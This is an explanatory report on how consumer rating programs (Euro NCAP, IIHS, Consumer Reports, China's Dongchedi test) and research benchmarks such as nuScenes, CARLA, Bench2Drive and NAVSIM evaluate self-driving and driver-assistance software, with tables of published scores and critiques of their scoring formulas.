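NHTSA has a five-star program for crash tests, and Colford, in *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, proposed a similar program for self-driving software. Regulators could start with the 100 most common scenarios, such as merging into freeway traffic, and run the first tests in simulation. They would use different scenarios for highways, city streets and residential neighborhoods. Developers could suggest scenarios without having to hand over their private ones. Colford argued that a Level 4 car that couldn't handle the tests should not be on public roads.

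Colford was head of policy at Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, so the company would probably benefit from such a rule. The rule is still a sensible start, because examiners can cheaply repeat simulated tests for each new software version. However, a set of common situations would mainly identify bad systems. To award stars, an examiner would also need cases hard enough to distinguish good systems from one another.

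Driving is harder to rate than crash protection. A crash test result largely applies wherever the car is driven, and the car's frame stays the same after it leaves the factory. Driving software encounters different situations in each city, and its developer may replace it several times a year.

NHTSA has added pass-or-fail tests of driver assistance to its star-rating program. The 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first model to pass, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. These tests cover technology that helps a person drive, so a pass doesn't show how well the car would drive itself.

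### Euro NCAP's grades for driver assistance

Euro NCAP has graded Level 2 systems since 2020, separately from its star ratings. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives a car three scores of up to 100 points each.

**Driver engagement** covers whether the car keeps its driver informed and involved. Information for buyers, displays that show whether the system is on, driver monitoring, and how well the car shares the steering each count for a quarter of the points. To test the steering, an examiner drives at 45 miles per hour and swerves slightly, as if avoiding a pothole. The car gets full marks if the wheel is easy to turn and the system keeps helping throughout. The car earns monitoring points for detecting long looks away from the road, repeated short glances and phone use.

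**Vehicle assistance** covers the help the car provides, including adjusting to speed limits, staying in the lane, and slowing for cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians ahead.

**Safety backup** rates how the car responds when something goes wrong. Examiners block a camera or radar sensor and check that the system does not start or switches off. They also test automatic braking and whether the car can stop safely if the driver becomes unresponsive. A car gets extra points if it can move to the emergency lane before stopping.

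The total is calculated like this:

Total = the lower of driver engagement and vehicle assistance + safety backup.

A car needs 160 of the 200 possible points for "Very good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry". Euro NCAP adds the lower of the assistance and engagement scores to the backup score, because the more help a car gives, the more it has to do to keep its driver engaged. A car with perfect scores for assistance and backup but 30 for engagement would get 130 points, a "Moderate" grade. The formula makes sense for cars that need supervision, but it would penalize a robotaxi for having no driver to engage, however well it drove.

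Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (June 2025) gave results for nine cars. In the table, "assistance competence" is the lower of the engagement and assistance scores. Adding it to the backup score and applying the 2026 thresholds reproduces Euro NCAP's grade for every car.

| Car | Assistance competence | Safety backup | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
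| Porsche Macan | 85 | 92 | 177 | Very good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83 | 89 | 172 | Very good |
| Renault 5 | 73 | 92 | 165 | Very good |
| Kia EV3 | 74 | 88 | 162 | Very good |
| Xpeng G9 | 71 | 71 | 142 | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62 | 79 | 141 | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62 | 72 | 134 | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65 | 62 | 127 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30 | 94 | 124 | Moderate |

The Tesla had the best backup score and by far the worst competence score. Euro NCAP objected that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's advertising suggested full automation. The steering also resisted the driver, and the system switched off when the driver overrode it. The MG had middling scores on both but got the same grade as the Tesla, so a buyer who saw only the grade would miss how different the two cars were.

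Under the 2026 protocol, a name with a form of the word "assist" earns 10 points, while a name with "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive" earns none. Accurate marketing earns another 5. If the Model S scored nothing for its name or marketing, full marks for both could have raised its total from 124 to 139, one point short of "Good", with no change in how it drove.

Tesla has since renamed FSD, its more advanced system, in Europe. It became "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026 after pressure from regulators, according to International Business Times UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026). The new name should get all 10 points. EU countries may vote on approving the system on December 15, as ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reported. (ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, campaigns for safer roads.)

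Grading the name of a Level 2 system is reasonable, because a driver who thinks the car can drive itself may stop watching the road. But the grade depends very little on driving skill. Curves, roundabouts, junctions without right of way, traffic lights and stop signs are worth 0.6 points each, or 3 of the 200 in total, so a system that handles red lights perfectly gains at most 0.6 points over one that ignores them. These weights suit highway assistance, for which Euro NCAP originally designed the grades, but not a system that drives through cities.

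Since 2026, a bad assistance system can also lower a car's star rating. If the system gets less than half the points for either driver monitoring or sharing the steering, the car gets no points for driver monitoring in its star rating, even if the system is an optional extra.

### IIHS and Consumer Reports

IIHS rates only the safeguards in partial automation systems. It studied Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, and it regards the technology as a convenience that may tempt drivers to stop paying attention. Its ratings of "good", "acceptable", "marginal" and "poor" depend on driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures and other design features. To be rated "good", a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and give visible and audible warnings if the driver's attention drifts.

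IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024, for 14 systems from nine brands. No system was rated "good", Lexus's Teammate was "acceptable", two systems were "marginal" and 11 were "poor", according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). IIHS president David Harkey told PropertyCasualty360 (2024) that each category had at least one system that did well, so manufacturers already knew how to fix the problems, in some cases with only a software update.

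Consumer Reports gives more credit for driving. Its staff test cars on a track and on a 50-mile loop of public roads, and score them in five categories. According to Motor1, these are capability and performance, keeping the driver engaged, ease of use, making clear when the system is safe to use, and dealing with an unresponsive driver.

In October 2023 Consumer Reports ranked 17 systems after 40 tests, and Autoblog (2023) listed the scores. Ford's BlueCruise came first with 84 points, followed by General Motors' Super Cruise with 75 and Mercedes-Benz's system with 72. Tesla's Autopilot was eighth with 61, and an older Hyundai system was last with 47. Consumer Reports praised BlueCruise for clearly showing when a driver could take their hands off the wheel.

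Five months later, IIHS rated no Ford system higher than "marginal". Both organizations could be right, because they measured different things. Consumer Reports ranked the systems against each other and counted several things besides safeguards, while IIHS compared each system's safeguards with a fixed standard that most of the industry failed to meet.

It also isn't clear how strongly any of these ratings relate to crashes. Euro NCAP wrote in its roadmap that its assistance grades relate "only indirectly" to casualty reductions, which was one reason to keep them separate from the stars. It said it might fully combine the two if real-world data confirmed that assistance systems reduced crashes.

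### China's test of driving through hazards

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi ran a test much closer to what the passenger in Austin would want. Dongchedi belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and worked with the state broadcaster CCTV. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) described how Dongchedi closed a highway for several days and sent 36 car models with Level 2 systems into staged hazards. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* covered a separate test that Dongchedi then ran on city roads.

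The test had six highway scenarios and nine city scenarios, including sudden lane changes, trucks blocking the way and pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. Each car had one attempt at each scenario. To pass, it had to stay in its lane or stop in time without the driver's help and without braking too hard, according to TeslaMagz, a Tesla fan site.

iChongqing reported that no model passed every scenario and that the average pass rate was 35.74 percent. At a nighttime construction site with a truck, 47 percent of the cars avoided danger. When a child ran into the road, 58 percent stopped. Fifteen models failed every highway scenario, and one failed every city scenario.

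TeslaMagz published highway results for individual models, including these:

| Car | Highway scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 |
| Xpeng G6 | 3 of 6 |
| AITO M9 | 3 of 6 |
| BYD Z9GT | 3 of 6 |
| Li Auto L6 | 1 of 6 |
| Xiaomi SU7 Ultra | 1 of 4 |
| NIO ES6 | 1 of 4 |
| Zeekr 001 | 0 of 6 |

iChongqing says every model was tested in every scenario, but the list has results for only four or five highway scenarios for some cars. If those cars were not tested in the others, their scores are not fully comparable with those of the other models.

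Each car attempted each scenario only once, so luck could easily change the ranking. A car with a 65 percent chance of passing each highway scenario would pass at least five of the six about a third of the time, and no more than three about a third of the time. The gap between one Tesla and the Xpeng could therefore be chance, although a second Tesla did equally well, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A car with the same 65 percent chance would fail all six less than once in 500 tests, so luck alone almost certainly does not explain the gap between the top and bottom cars.

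The city results were less consistent. The Model X passed eight of nine scenarios, while the Model 3 passed five. The difference between the cars may be real, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Ten attempts at each scenario would have made the ranking much more reliable, but would have required ten times as many runs on a closed road.

Tesla said publicly that rankings were not the goal, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). But TechNode (2025) reported that Musk promoted a post saying that Tesla had achieved "the top results in China despite having no local training data". Dongchedi presented the test as public education about driver assistance. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) noted that Tesla charged about $9,000 for its system, while BYD and Xiaomi included theirs in the price of the car.

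Within two months, Tesla did badly on Euro NCAP's competence score and very well in Dongchedi's test in China. The tests covered different software and used different scoring criteria. Euro NCAP graded Autopilot, while Dongchedi tested Tesla's Chinese version of FSD. Dongchedi gave no points for a cautious system name or a driver-monitoring camera, and Euro NCAP gave few for getting around a construction site.

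The Chinese test comes close to meeting the four requirements for a public test. An outside organization put cars from many makers through the same scenarios, used the same definition of a pass and published the failures. The results can't show how often those cars would crash, because nobody weighted the scenarios by how common they are. The test also used cars that people can buy, and an examiner can't get most robotaxis that way.

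### Testing a car that nobody can buy

Euro NCAP's test car must be one that a dealer could legally sell to the public, and its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) requires the model to go on sale in the same calendar year as its rating. If nobody has registered one by the end of March the following year, Euro NCAP suspends the rating until there are at least 100 registrations. Waymo doesn't sell its robotaxis, so they couldn't keep a rating under these rules.

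The rules are meant to ensure that customers get the same car that the laboratory tested. For a robotaxi, an examiner could arrive at the depot unannounced and choose any car due to carry passengers that day, but only if the company allowed it or a regulator required it.

Tesla's customer cars are easier to get, but testing one wouldn't necessarily show how its robotaxis drive. The examiner would need to know whether both run the same software and whether remote staff help the robotaxis in ways they don't help customer cars.

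An examiner could still ride as a passenger without the companies' cooperation. Suppose one robotaxi service brakes sharply for no good reason, or stops somewhere dangerous to let a passenger out, on one ride in ten, and another does so on one ride in 20. By the formula used earlier for crash rates, an examiner would need about 470 rides with each service to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ten people each taking ten rides a day could finish in less than two weeks.

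In a consumer test of two robotaxi services, passengers should use ordinary accounts so that the companies couldn't give them special treatment. They would also need to travel between the same places at the same times with both services. The test could compare comfort, legal driving and reliability, but 470 short trips would provide almost no information about crashes. It would also leave out the rare dangers that matter most, because nobody could responsibly push a child dummy in front of a robotaxi on a public street.

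Existing consumer rating programs were not designed for cars that drive themselves. Euro NCAP's July 2026 assistance protocol covers Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. *Remarks on Safety and Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (Wallace, 2025) describes Consumer Reports' evaluations as covering Level 2 systems too. In 2022, Euro NCAP said it was "too early to say" whether it could extend its grades to cars that drive without supervision but may ask a person to take over. It suggested that situations beyond the minimum in the United Nations rules could help it compare such cars.

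### Keeping a score up to date

Euro NCAP's star ratings last between six and nine years, covering the rest of the three-year period in which it tested the car and the next two three-year periods. Every year, the maker must confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would keep test scores within 10 percent and the overall rating at least as high. Otherwise, Euro NCAP may suspend the rating.

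A yearly check works for a crash structure and perhaps for automatic brakes, but it is too slow for a robotaxi. A new software version might fix one problem and introduce another within days. Euro NCAP acknowledged in its roadmap that updates sent over the internet challenge "the concept of a valid rating". A robotaxi rating could include the exact software version and expire when the developer replaces it. The examiner could run each new version through simulated tests before renewing the rating, and repeat a smaller set of track tests less often to check the simulator.

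Passengers would also need to know which software version was driving their car. Companies often install updates gradually, so two robotaxis on the same street might have different ratings. An app could display the version before each ride, but developers have generally preferred to keep such details confidential.

### Scores for different places and conditions

Developers build their cars for different roads, so a single star rating would either penalize a car for roads it never uses or reward a company for avoiding difficult roads. Separate scores for freeways, city streets and residential areas would solve most of this problem. Colford's proposal includes separate scenario sets, and Euro NCAP already limits its grade to highways and roads between towns. For each robotaxi service, a city could publish a driving score for the streets it covers and the share of the city it covers. If a company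 then raised its driving score by leaving out difficult neighborhoods, passengers would see that its coverage had shrunk.

Weather and time of day also matter. Euro NCAP wrote in 2022 that its track tests took place under "very idealised conditions". It planned more variation in light, weather and the appearance of test targets, but warned that rain, fog and low sun are hard to reproduce. A robotaxi rating should at least list which of these conditions the examiner tested.

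### Makers who prepare for the test

Carmakers prepare for published ratings, as developers would for a driving test, and Euro NCAP tries to ensure that this preparation leads to real improvements. If a test reveals an unexpected problem, the maker can ask for a repeat once it has found the cause, put a fix into production and updated the cars already on the road. The maker must pay for the work, and the original test must have taken place no later than four months after the first customer deliveries. A robotaxi company could usually update every car more easily because it controls the fleet.

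Varying the tests also helps, but each variation takes time. For driver monitoring, Euro NCAP has carmakers predict their own scores and provide evidence, and a laboratory then checks some of the claims. This keeps the number of tests manageable but relies more on the carmaker. A robotaxi examiner would similarly have to choose between running thousands of simulations independently and checking a sample of the developer's results.

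### Who would pay

Euro NCAP says its costs are rising as cars become more complicated. When a manufacturer sponsors a test, it normally chooses the laboratory. That could encourage laboratories to be lenient, so Euro NCAP doesn't let a brand use the same one more than three times in a row. It also publishes the procedure and keeps final responsibility for the choice of laboratory.

Other rating organizations have different sources of funding. American insurers fund IIHS and save money when people crash less. Consumer Reports is a nonprofit with members across the United States. Either could probably test robotaxis more independently than an organization that needed each developer to pay for its own rating.

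Ordinary car ratings help millions of people choose among many models, while only a few companies run robotaxis, so detailed tests might be expensive per rating. Cities and insurers could share the cost, since they would use the results to issue permits or set premiums. Developers could also pay into a common fund, provided they couldn't choose the examiner or block the results.

### Industry leaderboards

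Some existing rankings include robotaxi companies, but they don't test the cars. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, publishes a leaderboard that compares companies' strategies and how well they carry them out. Others rank companies by funding, partnerships or number of cars. Such rankings can help investors judge which companies are likely to last, or help carmakers choose partners.

Leaderboards of self-driving companies don't measure how the cars drive. A company could rise after raising $2 billion or signing an agreement with a large manufacturer, even if its software hadn't changed. Another could have excellent software but rank low because of a poor business plan. A passenger might reasonably care whether a robotaxi company will still exist next year, but that has little to do with how its car will handle a junction.

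## Research benchmarks for driving software

Researchers have compared rival driving systems on shared tests, called benchmarks, for almost twenty years, whereas industry leaderboards rank companies without testing their cars. In 2007, researchers tested real cars. Since then they have mostly used recorded drives and simulators, so a team can enter its software without owning a car.

### A race for driverless cars

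The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held two desert races before it held a city driving contest. DARPA (2014) reported that the best of 15 vehicles covered 7.5 miles of a 142-mile course in 2004, and that five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in 2005. The city contest, called the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California.

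Eighty-nine teams applied, and 35 reached the eight days of qualifying tests. Their cars had to merge into two-way traffic, park between other cars, take turns at four-way stops and turn around at roadblocks. Eleven teams reached the final. According to DARPA, the teams got a map two days in advance but learned which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before they started, so they couldn't rehearse the route. Professional drivers in 30 Ford sedans provided traffic.

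Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that 150 DARPA officials judged the cars using California's driver handbook. The ranking depended on time and on how well each car obeyed the rules. By mid-morning, officials had removed almost half of the finalists, including a truck that they stopped moments before it drove into a building. Six cars finished. The Stanford Racing Team had the first car across the line, but Carnegie Mellon University's car won the $2 million prize after officials had gone through the times and infractions overnight. (A later DARPA page has the Carnegie Mellon car crossing first, 19 minutes ahead, which seems to confuse the order at the line with the official times.)

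The race nearly met all four requirements for a public test. The cars drove the same course under the same rules, outside officials judged them, and DARPA announced the winners, though not the final adjusted scores. But one race provides little evidence about safety. The final covered about 55 miles, and driving that far without a crash shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that a car averages less than one crash every 18 miles.

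DARPA didn't hold a fourth race and gave no reason in its 2014 account. It had held the races to speed up the development of vehicles that could replace people in dangerous military work, such as supply convoys. By 2014, carmakers, technology companies and universities were developing the technology themselves, and DARPA had moved on to contests in disaster robotics, radio and computer security. It probably thought the races had achieved their purpose. They were never meant to rank commercial cars for the public, and no other agency took on that task.

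### Comparing a plan with a recording

Recorded drives are a much cheaper way to test software. The best-known collection is nuScenes, which contains data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). The software receives a recording up to a certain moment and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Researchers then measure how far the planned positions are from where the human driver went. They call this open-loop testing because the plan doesn't affect the rest of the recording, even if it would have driven the car into a wall.

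A plan's distance from the path a human driver took is a poor measure of its danger. Suppose the human stopped two meters behind a truck. A plan to stop five meters behind the truck has an error of three meters but is harmless. A plan to go 2.5 meters farther than the human did has a smaller error but would hit the truck.

According to *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* (Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues, 2024), the nuScenes team deliberately didn't propose using the dataset to test planning. A 2018 study had already found that open-loop errors do not reliably predict how well software drives. Other researchers started using nuScenes to test planning around 2022 anyway, and the practice spread after a paper that relied on it won a major award.

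In May 2023, Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a small neural network called AD-MLP in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. The network received the car's speed and past movements but nothing from the cameras or lidar. Its average error was still about 20 percent lower than that of systems that used those sensors.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) made the test stricter in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They removed the past movements, because a human driver had produced them and they might reveal the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two prominent research systems, UniAD and VAD. The table gives averages for plans one, two and three seconds ahead.

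| System | Distance from the human's path | Plans that hit another road user | Plans that hit a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
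| VAD, the same but with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

Ego-MLP's planned path came closest to the human driver's, although the model had no data about the car's surroundings. Going straight at the current speed also beat the camera-only version of UniAD on that measure. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones increased its average error by only nine centimeters, but the error rose to 3.19 meters when Li and colleagues gave it half the car's true speed. VAD was planning mostly from the car's speed and hardly using its camera images.

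This works on nuScenes because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9 percent of the data, and a car driving straight usually continues the same way for the next three seconds.

Li and colleagues added the road-edge measure to catch plans that leave the road, and Ego-MLP does score worse on it. But a system can also score well on it by barely moving. When they gave VAD data indicating that the car was standing still, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its plans hit a road edge only 1.23 percent of the time, less often than any system in the table. They also found that a step in UniAD that moves its plans away from other road users cut collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 percent, which would look like an improvement on its own, but raised road-edge hits from 1.72 to 7.83 percent.

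Jaeger and colleagues now ask reviewers to reject papers whose claims rest only on planning results on nuScenes. They do not object to using nuScenes to test how well software detects objects.

### Letting the software drive

In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the car, and the car's new position determines what sensor data the software receives next. If the car drifts toward the curb, it will hit the curb unless the software corrects the steering. Most researchers run these tests in CARLA, a free simulator released in 2017 that generates images and other sensor data for an artificial town.

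The CARLA team also runs a public leaderboard. Entrants upload their software to a server, which tests it on secret routes through freeways, cities and countryside in different weather, so they can't choose easy roads or report made-up results.

nuPlan, another closed-loop benchmark, uses about 300 hours of real traffic from four cities. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and other road users either follow their recorded paths or react to the car. The software doesn't have to detect anything, because nuPlan gives it a map and the positions of nearby road users. The score combines progress, comfort and obeying the rules, but a serious safety failure sets it to zero.

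The newer official routes on CARLA's leaderboard are seven to ten kilometers long and full of hazards. Most systems scored close to zero on them, so the leaderboard could not show which systems were better. Bench2Drive, which also uses CARLA, therefore has 220 routes of only about 150 meters, each containing one of 44 scenarios. *BLUE* (2026) explains that the scenarios cover five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying signs.

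### Calculating a driving score

CARLA's main measure is the driving score. It is the percentage of the route that the car completes, reduced for each infraction, and the leaderboard averages it over all routes. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a number below 1: 0.7 for running a red light, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes 90 percent of a route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle gets

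90 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 37.8.

A car that stops safely at 40 percent of the route, with no infractions, gets 40.

Entrants noticed that a car could score higher by stopping before the end of the route. Suppose a car would run red lights at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.7⁴ = 24. If it stops just before the third light, it scores about 60 × 0.7² = 29. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reported that stopping early significantly affected scores on long routes without improving the driving.

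In March 2025, the CARLA team changed the formula to stop this. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the infractions go into a divisor:

driving score = route completion / (1 + the sum of the penalties).

The penalties are now 0.4 for a red light, 0.7 for a vehicle and 1.0 for a pedestrian. The car that runs four red lights gets 100/2.6 = 38 if it finishes and about 60/1.8 = 33 if it stops before the third, so finishing is better. The first example also comes out differently:

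| Drive | Score in version 2.0 | Score in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the route, one red light run, one vehicle hit | 37.8 | 42.9 |
| 40% of the route, no infractions | 40 | 40 |
| The whole route, one pedestrian hit | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, a car that hits a pedestrian and drives on to its destination scores higher in both versions than one that stops safely after 40 percent of the route, so a driving score should not be read as a safety rating.

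Bench2Drive still multiplies penalties. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the older penalty factors for it, so the car in the first example would get 37.8 there. Route length strongly affects such a score. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometer would get 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 on a ten-kilometer route. If researchers cut the same drive into 67 short routes, ten would include a collision and score 60, the other 57 would score 100, and the average would be 94. A high score on Bench2Drive therefore doesn't mean a system could drive across a city.

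### NAVSIM, a method in between

Closed-loop tests can take hours per system, and the results vary from run to run. NAVSIM is a compromise. It gives the software real recorded sensor data and asks for a four-second plan, as in an open-loop test. It then simulates the car following that plan while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. Instead of measuring the distance from the human's path, it checks what would have happened:

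score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × safe gap + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

Each item ranges from 0 to 1. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road normally scores 0. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80 percent of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 92 out of 100. A car that sat still on an open road would score 7/12, or 58, so NAVSIM is fairly lenient toward excessive caution.

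*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores to see which open-loop metric best predicts closed-loop driving. The old distance measure predicted it poorly. Of seven systems, UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the numbers in its table give −0.14. (A perfect predictor would get −1, because a lower error should go with a higher score.) With seven systems, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

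NAVSIM did much better: across eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The progress part of the score alone predicted closed-loop results better (0.83) than the collision part alone (0.45), probably because all eight systems avoided almost all collisions in NAVSIM.

Eight is a small sample, and there was one large exception. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it lost points for driving too cautiously and slowly. Their explanation is uncertain, because *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive leaves speed out of its driving score, while the paper *SafeDrive* lists a penalty for slow driving. The choice of rules can change a score substantially. Another system, Hydra-NeXt,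 scores 65.9 with the speed penalty and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's own rules.

Wang and colleagues also describe a study by Waymo researchers, who found that open-loop errors predict closed-loop failures among models of the same design, but not across different designs. A developer can therefore use open-loop tests to compare versions of its own software, but outsiders can't use them to compare Waymo with Tesla.

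### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. Wang and colleagues collected most of the results below. The TransFuser++ result comes from *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

| System | Driving score | Routes finished in time without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| SimLingo (2025) | 86.0 | 67.3% |
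| HiP-AD (2025) | 86.8 | 69.1% |
| TransFuser++ with a collision-awareness module (2026) | 87.0 | 72.0% |
| DiffRefiner (2026) | 87.1 | 71.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 (2026) | 89.2 | 70.0% |

The improvement since UniAD is far too large to be luck, but the top five systems are too close to rank reliably. Only about three points separate them, and according to Wang and colleagues, the same system can score about five points higher or lower between runs. With 220 routes, chance alone could also move a 70 percent success rate by about six points in either direction. Even the best of these systems fails on more than a quarter of the routes, each about one or two city blocks long.

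Many systems have also been trained on the kinds of scenarios used in the test. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an official training set of 10,000 short clips that covers the same 44 scenarios in 12 towns. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* acknowledges that systems are trained in the towns where they are later tested, which makes the test more like driving in a familiar area than in a new one.

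In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much this familiarity helps. They built 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has an ordinary CARLA scenario, and the other has the same location and traffic but one change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. They ran seven trained systems three times on each route, and the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the altered routes. SimLingo and TransFuser++ were less than a point apart on the ordinary routes, at 79.3 and 78.5 percent, but about six points apart on the altered ones, at 55.0 and 61.1 percent.

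The failures suggest that the systems had memorized cues. The researchers blocked the road with a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road. The four best systems had handled the ordinary route almost perfectly, but all failed completely at the wall, including TransFuser++, whose lidar could detect a solid surface. Another system, PlanT 2.0, needs no sensors because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. It drove around construction sites perfectly, but its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign.

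A hand-written, rule-based program that also received exact positions succeeded on 95.3 percent of the altered routes, so the routes were solvable. But the researchers had extended that program for the new scenarios, so its score doesn't show that rule-based programs are better at handling unexpected situations.

### Eight systems on one platform

Published scores are often based on different routes, rules and versions of CARLA. To avoid this, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight systems on one computer with the 2.1 scoring formula. They used four sets of complete routes and separately scored short scenarios such as leaving a parking space.

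| System | What it receives | Score on complete routes | Share of routes completed | Score on short scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions | 75.1 | 97.1% | 53.0 |
| CaRL | Exact positions | 74.4 | 84.7% | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite | Exact positions | 72.0 | 96.4% | 53.1 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 53.6 | 70.5% | 55.9 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Exact positions | 27.6 | 52.9% | 29.8 |
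| InterFuser | Cameras and lidar | 25.4 | 54.3% | 25.5 |
| TCP | Camera | 21.9 | 48.4% | 14.7 |
| MTR with an added controller | Exact positions | 20.4 | 89.8% | 30.4 |

Atasever and colleagues conclude that exact positions help most on long drives, where small errors can add up. That is plausible, but much of the gap between TransFuser++ and the top three comes from one set of routes, where TransFuser++ scored 2.5 after completing only 4.6 percent of the distance. It scored 55.3 on another set of similar length, so a setup problem may explain the low score better than bad driving. Without the low-scoring set, TransFuser++ would average 70.6, compared with 76.6 for PlanT 2.0.

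All eight systems had trouble with obstacles such as construction sites and opening car doors. PDM-Lite had the best average in that category, 35.9.

InterFuser's results show how poorly scores carry over between benchmarks. It led an earlier version of CARLA's leaderboard in June 2022 with 76.18, according to *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022). In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), its score dropped to about 25, though it beat three other systems on all four sets of routes. For that evaluation, Atasever and colleagues used different routes and a newer simulator, and had to adapt InterFuser's code for the simulator, so the lower score doesn't mean that the original was wrong.

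### Waymo's challenges

Waymo publishes some of its data and holds competitions for researchers. Atasever and colleagues describe a collection of more than 100,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from six cities. In the motion prediction challenge, entrants see one second of traffic and predict where up to eight road users will go over the next eight seconds. The main measures use the smallest error among an entrant's predictions for each road user. This rewards software for including the right possibility, but a car has to act before it is clear which prediction is right.

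MTR, the last system in the table, won this challenge in 2022. To make it drive, Atasever and colleagues retrained it and added a controller that turns its predictions into steering and braking. The combined system completed almost 90 percent of the distance but broke so many rules that it got the lowest score on complete routes. The controller left out many traffic rules, so MTR may not be the cause. Still, the result shows that winning a prediction contest is weak evidence of how a complete system will drive.

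Waymo also offers a simulator, Waymax, in which researchers can test planning software on scenes recorded by Waymo, but there is no public server where planners can compete. In all these projects, Waymo sets the tests for other people's software. Researchers can learn a lot from the data, but the rankings don't include the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis.

### Why robotaxi companies are missing

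No robotaxi service uses any of the systems in these tables. Jaeger and colleagues complain that many papers from industry include neither results on public benchmarks nor code, so other researchers can't tell whether the ideas work better than existing ones. Companies want to protect their code, and they have little to gain from a ranking their customers don't know.

A company that wanted to enter CARLA's leaderboard would first have to adapt its software. The leaderboard allows at most eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, and supplies its own kind of map. A robotaxi may have more sensors, in different places, and its software was trained on real images. If the software scored badly, nobody would know whether it drives badly or failed to interpret simulated images of an invented town.

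The simulated traffic is also imperfect, and unlike the Michigan test, CARLA's leaderboard doesn't estimate crashes per mile. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that doing well in CARLA doesn't show that a system would do well on real roads, but they consider it a necessary first step. It may not be necessary for a robotaxi, which could fail in CARLA because of the simulator's unfamiliar graphics and still drive well on real roads.

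Jaeger and colleagues think critics exaggerate the problem of realism. They know of no evidence that CARLA or nuPlan has led researchers to wrong conclusions. They point to TransFuser, a predecessor of TransFuser++, which researchers had developed entirely on artificial CARLA data. In a 2024 NAVSIM competition, which used real sensor data, a version of TransFuser beat most of the 463 submissions, and the winner was an extension of TransFuser. This is encouraging evidence that good ideas carry over from simulation to real data. But the organizers had set TransFuser up again for NAVSIM, so the result doesn't show that a particular trained system will rank the same on CARLA and NAVSIM.

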